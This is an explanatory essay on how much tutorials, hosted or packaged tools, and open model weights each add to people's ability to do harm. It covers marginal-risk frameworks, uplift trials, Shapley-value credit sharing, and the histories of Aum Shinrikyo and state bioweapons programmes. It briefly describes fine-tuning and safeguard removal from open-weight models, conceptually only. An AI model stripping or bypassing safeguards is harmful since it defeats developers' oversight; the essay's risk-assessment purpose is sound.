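# How much do tutorials, tools and model weights each help people do harm?

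## What can be released: instructions, packaged tools and model weights

People who build or study a technology often make part of it public. A laboratory prints its methods in a journal, a company sells an app, and an AI developer posts a trained model for download. Most people who use them have ordinary purposes, but a few mean harm. Disputes over publication in biology, computer security and AI are therefore about how much a release adds to what those few could already do.

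A publisher can release instructions, packaged tools or model weights. Instructions explain how to do something in words, pictures or video, and include papers, guides, tutorials and forum advice. A packaged tool is software or a service that does the task for users, who don't need to understand how it works. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most open-weight models are not fully "open source", because their developers withhold the training data and code. The question is which of these three kinds of release most changes who can do harm, and how we can tell.

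### Three ways to dub a home video

As a harmless example, suppose a family has a ten-minute film of a grandmother telling a story in Portuguese, and her grandson wants an English version for his children.

With a tutorial, he does the work himself. He learns an editing program, writes down what she says, translates it, records an English voice and fits it to the picture. This takes him several evenings, and he may need to buy a microphone. The result depends on his Portuguese and his ear, and the tutorial can't correct him if he mishears a word.

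With an app, he uploads the film, picks a language and waits a few minutes. He needs a phone and possibly a subscription. He learns nothing about dubbing, and he can't keep her songs in the original language unless the app has a setting for that.

A downloaded speech model is a large file that does nothing on its own. To use it, he has to find a computer with enough memory, install the software that runs the model and write or copy some code. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's Whisper as one example of an open model. Whisper turns recorded speech into text, so he would still need a second model, or his own voice, to produce the English audio. But he can keep the film on his own machine, process a thousand films as easily as one, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose such as his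 grandmother's dialect.

The third route demands more of users when the model is larger. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what is available from what people can use in practice. It estimated in early 2025 that running the largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A small version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are also public, ran on a personal computer.

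### What the publisher can still do afterwards

Packaged tools either run on the user's own device or are hosted on the provider's computers. The provider of a hosted tool can monitor, limit or close it after release.

| Release | Correcting it | Seeing how people use it | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | New edition, but old copies remain | No | Only the original page |
| App on the user's device | By update, if users install it | Only if the app reports back | New downloads stop; installed copies often keep working |
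| Hosted service | For every user at once | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | New version, which nobody has to adopt | Not when users run them on their own machines | Only from download sites |

A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted service. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

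The same model can be offered as a hosted service and as open weights. In early 2025 outside companies sold access to Llama 3.1 for about $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $16 per million returned, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Their customers avoid the $200,000 of hardware, but the company can filter what passes between the customer and the model, keep a log and cancel the account. None of these controls applies to someone who runs the same weights at home. Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater freedom to customise, local use, no way to recall the weights, and weak monitoring. All five come from who controls the computer and the file, and none requires the model to be more capable or dangerous.

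The contrast is less sharp in practice. Companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models they are running, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, which can undo safeguards even though the provider keeps the weights. Download sites can also remove a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers but not for motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. A determined person will choose the least supervised copy, and if they can run an unsupervised one, careful hosting elsewhere has no effect on them.

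### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much a given aid increases what a person can do. The dubbing app gives a great deal of uplift to a grandson who cannot edit film, because it lets him finish a film he otherwise couldn't make. Marginal uplift is the increase beyond what he could do with everything already available. If ten good dubbing apps exist, an eleventh has almost no marginal uplift, even if it works as well as the first. The baseline is the set of aids that a comparison group has, and a researcher can make nearly any uplift larger or smaller by changing the baseline.

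In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a baseline of public documents, search engines and ordinary software. They recommend testing people with those aids, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Testing the AI alone is meant to catch cases in which the person merely passes on its output. They measure uplift by dividing the score with AI by the score without it, so a ratio of 1 means no help. When people score zero without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new ability. The ratio needs to be read alongside the raw scores, because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 40 to 80 gives a ratio of only 2 despite adding ten times as many successes.

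Kapoor and colleagues use the related term "marginal risk" for the extra risk to society from deliberate misuse of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A release could give a few people large marginal uplift and still add little marginal risk, if hardly anyone wants to use it for harm or if defences hold. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can substantially raise total risk even if each one is acceptable compared with the one before.

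Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which uses the word only for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies that the aid helps, which is not always true.

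Help with a task is also different from learning to do it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Players with an AI assistant averaged 27.26 discs, compared with 21.52 for those without. The researchers found no reliable advantage once the assistant was gone, and the players who had scored best with it tended to do worse alone. If packaged tools work the same way, the uplift from a hosted service largely ends when the provider closes it, while people who learned from a tutorial keep the skill.

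A weakness of tutorials is that they don't convey tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from a teacher. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In dubbing, for example, it is the sense of when a line sounds wrong or a pause runs too long. The economic model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) assumes that no set of instructions is ever complete and that readers usually need tacit knowledge to interpret one. But as the "perhaps" in the definition allows, some of what counts as tacit today may only be knowledge that nobody has yet written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to draw tacit knowledge out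 of experts' behaviour and pass it to novices.

### Novices, skilled individuals and organised groups

An aid can greatly increase what one person can do but be useless to another. A novice lacks training in the field, while a skilled individual has the training but only one person's time and money. An organised group can divide the work and buy what it lacks.

AI companies describe possible attackers loosely and in different ways. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Emirati company G42 describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Magic, a coding start-up, is unusually exact, specifying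 a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. A trial with people who fit one company's definition of a novice may therefore be a poor guide to how another company's novices would perform.

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These fit the home video quite well. The tutorial makes up for missing knowledge if the reader has time, and the app makes up for missing technical skill. The weights mostly offer independence from a provider, which is most useful to someone who already has the skill and the hardware.

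Evidence from fact-checking, a harmless task, supports the idea that uplift depends on how skilled the user already is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. AI assistance that had helped them at first then no longer measurably improved their accuracy, and a version that showed the model's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

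It is less certain that the same holds for criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) records a disagreement among experts about how much AI would help groups at roughly the level of a cybercrime syndicate. Some expected it to help the weaker groups. Others replied that a group needs a fair amount of skill to become established at all, so a model would not help it much. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who gain information and troubleshooting but still have to do the physical work, from groups, which can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. States may gain the least relative to their already high capability, but a modest gain could matter more in their hands. Insiders are a separate problem because they already have a way past the checks. These cases differ too much for an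 average across them to describe any one accurately.

### How the layers feed one another

The layers are distinct in principle but hard to separate in use. Many apps are a simple interface over a model, and anyone with the skill can build one on an open-weight model without asking the model's developer. Using weights also depends on instructions and tools. Solaiman and colleagues note that setting up a model without an interface takes technical knowledge, and that free courses, code libraries and ready-made frameworks supply much of it to everyone, including malicious users.

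Skilled people can also do the difficult technical work once and share the result with people who lack the skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a report by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort users into four types, from ordinary users to actors with resources like a developer's own. They judge that the largest models mainly help the well-resourced, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and expertise. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download and run.

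A chatbot combines all three layers, because it is a packaged tool that is built on weights and produces instructions. Unlike a printed guide, it can answer the reader's specific questions, which may make tacit knowledge less important than it used to be. An AI agent is a model that carries out many steps by itself, for example by running programs, so its user may not have to follow instructions at all.

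When someone does harm with an app, the app's involvement doesn't show which release made the difference. The app might not exist without public weights, and most of its users might never have used the weights without it. Working out how much each contributed takes careful arithmetic and comparisons that researchers have seldom made. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly failed to establish the marginal risk of open models. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations lacked a systematic baseline, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open weights over closed ones as still unclear. The answer may also differ between fields. In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research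 institute, announced plans for separate case studies of autonomous weapons and language models because, it said, computing, data, talent and cost matter to different degrees in each.

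## How to divide the credit between instructions, tools and weights

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person would have managed without a given release, so they have to choose a baseline. For open-weight models, they usually compare the release with whatever was already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness this way, and Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for doing so in 2024.

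### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
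3. Existing defences: describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Ease of defence: work out how defenders could respond, perhaps by using the same models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

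An open model may write a more convincing fraudulent email than most fraudsters can, but if mail filters catch its messages as often as they catch messages written by people, the release has added little. An analyst can also compare the open model with a closed model that its developer hosts, but then has to check how well the developer's safeguards work, because users sometimes get round them.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models. Six described the threat clearly, but only one gave clear evidence of marginal risk. Two gave partial evidence and four gave none. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing it, such as running accounts and evading moderators. Kapoor and colleagues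 think distribution is probably the larger expense. A 2023 study of biological risk by Gopal and colleagues made no comparison with what people could already find online. The one complete analysis, by Thiel and colleagues, concerned computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They measured how common it already was and examined the existing defences, then assessed what open image models had changed.

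Kapoor and colleagues' finding that six out of seven analyses were incomplete is weaker than it sounds. They chose a single study for each kind of misuse, and some of those studies weren't designed to compare open models with anything. An incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong either, since failing to show that open models increase the risk is different from showing that they don't.

They also applied the framework to two cases. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. For digitally altered intimate images, they judged that open models added considerable risk and that defence was difficult.

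### Objections to judging by the margin

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or cover misuse nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further. They propose deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

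Other critics object to the measure itself, because the total risk may be intolerable even when the marginal risk is small. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast marginal risk with the absolute limits in older industries. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers instead choose among several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that baselines which include the latest models gradually rise. But European transport regulators also use a relative standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

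*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that a company adds no risk by weakening its safeguards if a rival's equally capable model already has weaker ones. For misuse, the argument holds only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely.

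In a puzzle from liability law, a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. By that test none of the five contributed anything, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. A commenter there gives an example with three AI developers. Each is 80% likely to build a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. One developer alone creates a 72% risk of catastrophe. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.28%, so the third seems to add only 2.88 percentage points. The developers are identical, so their apparent contributions differ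 only because of the order in which we count them.

These objections are strongest when a company uses marginal risk to justify a release. A developer still needs the marginal figure to predict what its own release will change.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A release can also help people trying to prevent harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare how much a release helps attackers and defenders.

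How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of an AI publication. A scientific insight most helps highly capable teams that would narrowly have missed it. Code is more useful to less capable people, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper. Weights most help those who couldn't afford to train the model. We should therefore expect the most important part to vary from person to person.

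Defenders benefit from a publication if it tells them something new, if a remedy exists and if they can spread it easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering knowledge favors attackers even more, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

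Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. In one case criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and society can't easily change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security, and that this fraction is larger than in computer security. Their argument is conceptual, with a few illustrations, and leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing. They recognise that some defenders, such as large social media companies, have more AI expertise than most attackers.

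Researchers often defend a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. Kapoor and colleagues, who take the marginal-risk approach, instead count existing material as part of the baseline. Which approach is right depends on the purpose. Existing material clearly affects what one more release will do, but if everyone in a field reasons that way, they can end up publishing things that nobody would have chosen to make public.

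### An experiment with eight groups

A randomised trial could directly measure how much instructions, tools and weights each contribute. Each can be present or absent, so the trial needs eight groups, one for each combination. Suppose researchers recruit people like the grandson who wanted an English version of his grandmother's film, randomly assign them to the groups and give them a weekend to make such a version. Judges who don't know which aids each person had then decide whether the result is watchable. The success rates below are invented.

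| Aids | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Instructions | 6% |
| Tool | 30% |
| Weights | 3% |
| Instructions and tool | 34% |
| Instructions and weights | 12% |
| Tool and weights | 32% |
| All three | 40% |

The weights add 1 point for people with no other aid, because few of them can get the model running. They add 2 points for people who have only the app and 6 for people who have the tutorial, whether or not they also have the app. The tutorial explains how to install and use the model. A trial with only two groups would measure only one of these figures.

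A real trial with two aids shows the same kind of interaction. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical novices at a Chinese hospital were taught to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Some had AI help while they trained, some while they made diagnoses, some at both stages and some at neither. Help in training, which works somewhat like instructions, made novices more accurate even when they later diagnosed without AI, but it improved accuracy more for those who also had AI during diagnosis.

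The eight-group trial would be expensive. About 30 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the app's 28-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 2 points that the weights add for app users would take about 8,400 people per group, or about 14,000 at the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams, or about 44 for each of three groups in four fields. Trials of a realistic size can detect the effect of a good packaged tool but would easily miss a small contribution from weights.

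The groups are also hard to keep apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines increasingly include AI, and that participants in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. In the dubbing trial, people given only the weights could look up a free guide in seconds.

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for this precision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a protocol with volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for such studies. It favors a rich description of how people work with the AI. Description is probably the better way to learn why an aid helps, but we can't use it to divide a gain between three aids.

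### Averaging over every order

Together the three aids raise the success rate from 2% to 40%, a gain of 38 points. If we credit each aid with what it adds on its own, instructions get 4 points, the tool 28 and weights 1, for a total of 33, which is 5 too few. If we instead credit each with what it adds when people already have the other two, they get 8, 28 and 6, for a total of 42, which is 4 too many.

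In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing out what several partners achieve together. Let the partners arrive one at a time, credit each with the increase on its arrival, and take the average over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value. Three layers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Instructions add | Tool adds | Weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
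| Instructions, tool, weights | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Instructions, weights, tool | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Tool, instructions, weights | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Tool, weights, instructions | 8 | 28 | 2 |
| Weights, instructions, tool | 9 | 28 | 1 |
| Weights, tool, instructions | 8 | 29 | 1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 28.2 | 3.7 |

Every row sums to 38, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The weights' share is (6 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 22/6. With n aids there are n! orders, so an aid's gain from joining a particular set of s others is multiplied by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the fraction of orders in which exactly those others come before it.

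Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares sum to the total, aids that always add the same amount get equal shares, and an aid that never adds anything gets nothing. If we add the results of two tasks, each aid's share of the combined result is the sum of its shares in the two tasks.

The rule also gives a sensible answer to the asbestos puzzle. Removing any single mine would still leave the worker ill, but if the mines are added in a random order, each has a one-in-five chance of being the second exposure, which causes the illness. Each mine therefore gets a fifth of the responsibility. In the example with three AI developers, each gets a third of the 89.28%, or 29.76 percentage points.

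The Shapley value is less useful for deciding what to release next, because it gives equal weight to orders of release that may never occur. If tutorials and apps are already widely available, a developer deciding whether to publish the weights should use the 6 points that publishing them would add. The Shapley value of 3.7 points is better suited to describing the weights' share of the result afterwards.

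### User effect and supplier effect

In the eight-group trial, researchers give each participant a finished app, so they measure the user effect, which is how much a layer helps the person who uses it directly. They don't measure the supplier effect, which is how much a layer helps someone make a tool for other people. Shevlane and Dafoe point to the supplier effect when they note that even a publication without code often prompts further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply.

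Suppose the app's maker built it on the published speech model and couldn't have built it otherwise. Without the weights there would be no app, so the success rate for "tool" would be 2% instead of 30%, and the rate for "instructions and tool" would be 6% instead of 34%. If we repeat the averaging with those two changes, about half of the tool's credit moves to the weights. The tool's share drops from 28.2 to 14.2 points, the weights' share rises from 3.7 to 17.7, and the instructions' share stays at 6.2.

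The maker could often have paid for access to a closed model instead, or found another alternative. If there were a 50% chance that an equally good app would exist without the published weights, the shares would be halfway between the two calculations, at 21.2 points for the tool and 10.7 for the weights. Trials of users can't measure that chance, so researchers have to study the suppliers and find out which models their tools run on, what they used before and what they do when a model is no longer available.

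### Tasks with many steps

The app in the example does almost the whole job. But many harmful projects require a series of steps that must all succeed, so risk modellers often estimate each step separately. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), for example, divides cyberattacks into seven steps and assesses what AI adds to each.

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. An aid that makes one step certain to succeed raises that chance to only 4.0%, while an aid that raises every step from 70% to 80% brings it to 10.7%. Modest help with every step can therefore be worth more than perfect help with one. Neither aid helps if any step remains impossible for the person.

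The steps in a real task are rarely independent. People can often retry a step that failed, and someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. A group can also hire someone for the step it can't do. These complications change the numbers, but a large improvement on a test of one step is still weak evidence of a large improvement in the whole task.

Uplift ratios are also very uncertain when success is rare. If 2 out of 100 people succeed without the weights and 3 out of 100 succeed with them, the ratio is 1.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9. One more success in the second group would raise the ratio to 2. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that developers publish confidence intervals with the ratio.

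### From uplift per user to total harm

Total harm also depends on how many people try. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes an approach that combines how often someone starts an attempt, how likely they are to complete the chain of events and how much harm results. An uplift trial measures only the chance of completion.

A tool can add more by increasing the number of attempts than by raising the success rate. Suppose that, before the app exists, 100 families with the tutorial try to dub a film and 6% succeed, which makes 6 films. With the app, 10,000 families with the tutorial try and 34% succeed, which makes 3,400. The original 100 families would have made 34 films with the app, so their higher success rate accounts for only 28 of the 3,394 additional films. The other 3,366 come from families who wouldn't have tried without the app. Researchers can't see this effect in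 a trial where they ask everyone to make an attempt.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each part of a scenario separately. It first sets values for a world without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates what the models change. The baseline values can draw on records of real events, while the estimates of what the models change rely more on judgement.

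Which layer deserves the most attention also depends on how much harm each success does. If thousands of people each harm one victim, an app that attracts many new users is likely to matter most. If a single success could kill thousands, slightly improving the chances of a few skilled people, who are best able to use weights, could matter more.

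## What past weapons programmes and published research show about know-how

For a long time, the best evidence on written know-how came from groups that had tried to build biological or chemical weapons with access to the scientific literature, because researchers can't give volunteers instructions for a real weapon and see how far they get. These cases show which obstacles mattered to people who were seriously trying. But nobody can rerun a programme with a better manual or teacher, so historians have no comparison group and have to infer what the instructions contributed.

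### One group, two results

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio and became a cult that wanted to hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive yet found outside a state. The programme's head had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine, followed by doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

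The cult attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

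Much of what we know about the difference comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. The team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig attributed the difference to the "hands-on feel" that growing bacteria takes, whereas someone with suitable training in chemistry can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria.

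This comparison is unusually good for a historical case because both programmes had the same leader, money and motive. But it doesn't isolate the effect of know-how, because the chemical programme could also buy its equipment and materials on the open market, and that alone might explain part of its success.

Poor management also held the cult back. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please its leader, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police were slow to investigate, but when they arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume the work until 1992. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the biological programme had so many problems that solving any one of them would not have saved it. Some were inherent in the work, and others were bungling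 that a more careful group might avoid. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Four state programmes

Most states also struggled, despite having far more money and staff than Aum. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely meets expectations, however much a government spends. The book compares Aum with four state programmes and draws on interviews with former staff of the American and Soviet programmes. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) summarise the book's findings and debate them with its author.

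| Programme | Advantages | What held it back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost three decades; scientists from leading universities | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation | Working weapons that did not suit the military |
| Soviet Union | More money, people and facilities; a long research tradition | Secrecy, fragmentation, political interference, faked results | Working weapons, but little of what it sought in its last 20 years |
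| Iraq | A reasonably strong scientific base at the start | Party loyalists in place of scientists; fear and violence | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Freedom from political and military control | A director who used its resources for personal gain | No weapon capable of mass casualties |

Perhaps the most striking evidence is how long these programmes took to acquire know-how. In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that recruited excellent virologists in the 1970s. They took about five years to learn the weapons-specific side of the work, even though experienced staff from another facility trained them. The American programme had no such teachers, and its veterans told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

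She also recalls asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He first said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know or someone else they would need to recruit, until he concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists reacted the same way. Asking about every stage invites a list of difficulties, and veterans may enjoy stressing how hard their work was. Still, their first answers suggest that experts easily forget how much they know.

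How often these programmes failed depends on the definition of success. One of the reviewers, Jacques Hymans, complains that the book never gives a clear one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. South Africa's programme failed by that standard, but Hymans points out that its main task was to develop weapons for assassination, and that death squads used them extensively. The definition also excludes the crude salmonella attack that a cult carried out in Oregon in 1984. Hymans adds that armies want precise, predictable weapons that spare their own troops, so a weapon that disappoints generals could still kill many people. The cases are therefore better evidence about weapons of war than about smaller or cruder attacks.

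The reviewers also ask how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book says. Hymans suggests that its size gave scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits a few facility directors and political figures who worked around the system. Her framework has at least eight factors, including management style, foreign help and political priority, but she has only five programmes to test it on, so several explanations will fit the cases equally well.

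The sample is also skewed. Three of the five programmes never produced a working weapon by her definition, and researchers could question Aum's leaders only because the police had caught them. Groups that gave up early or succeeded in secret would leave little trace.

### Why documents fall short

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the delays on the need for tacit knowledge. Laboratory workers constantly adapt published methods to their own equipment and materials, and they seldom write the changes down. A reader has to rediscover those changes by trial and error or learn them from someone who knows them. In a large project, the necessary skills are spread across many people, who have to work together long enough to learn from one another. Secrecy, fear and frequent reorganisation make that harder, so a badly run programme can have all the right documents and still get little use from them.

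She uses the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words, but they only find out what needs explaining when they work side by side. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to explain, so people can pass it on only through long collaboration.

An organisation can lose the ability to make something it once made. In the early 2000s the US government tried to resume production of a foam for its Trident missile warheads. Specialists had retired since the Cold War, and the work ran into technical problems and rising costs. Aum seems to have suffered a similar loss when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

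Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security and has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that governments' threat analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge people need to use it. She said this in a 2013 talk on her book about bioweapons assessments, according to Patel's write-up. An analyst who counts published papers and laboratory equipment but ignores tacit knowledge will overestimate what a group can do.

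If this argument is right, instructions help people who already have related skills much more than they help novices. That fits Aum's record fairly well. Even then, written knowledge isn't harmless, because a skilled team still saves time by reading about what others have done.

### When someone sells the skill as a product

The main reply is that a skill doesn't have to pass from one person to another if somebody builds it into a product. Detecting a pregnancy from a hormone once took a laboratory and trained staff, but now anyone who can read the result of a home test can do it.

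Biology has moved some way in this direction. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, compares synthetic biology to computing, where programmers went from writing ones and zeros to using languages that hide the details. A much easier method of editing genes appeared just as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book, and Eden asks whether the book's argument will hold for tools like that.

Companies also sell the laboratory work itself. DNA synthesis used to be confined to specialised facilities, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes it as widely available from commercial providers and, increasingly, from benchtop machines. Like a hosted service, a provider that makes DNA to order can check the customer and refuse the order, but it doesn't see what people make on their own machines. The same review describes a robotic system that grows cells about as well as people do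 by hand.

Video may show some of what text leaves out. Someone learning to bake can see how sticky the dough should be and how hard the baker pushes it, and can replay the difficult part. Video probably helps most with the skills that Collins thinks people could explain if they noticed them. But it gives learners no feedback on what has gone wrong with their own dough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that success still depends on teams that build up particular skills over years, and she rejects the idea that equipment is a "black box" anyone can use. A kit or service usually takes over one step, and the user still has to choose it, combine it with the other steps and work out what to do when it fails. As in the ten-step example earlier, removing one obstacle does little if several others remain.

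Both sides could be right about different tasks, and the answer for a given task can change as companies turn more of its steps into products. This limits what we can learn from the old cases. The American programme ended in 1969, the Soviet one in the early 1990s and Aum's by 1995. None of these groups could order what a laboratory can order today, or ask an AI model about a failed experiment. Randomised trials and tests of AI agents have begun to examine how much difference that makes.

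### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The tacit-knowledge argument affects whether scientists should leave dangerous details out of their papers. In late 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had produced versions that spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel with no power to stop publication.

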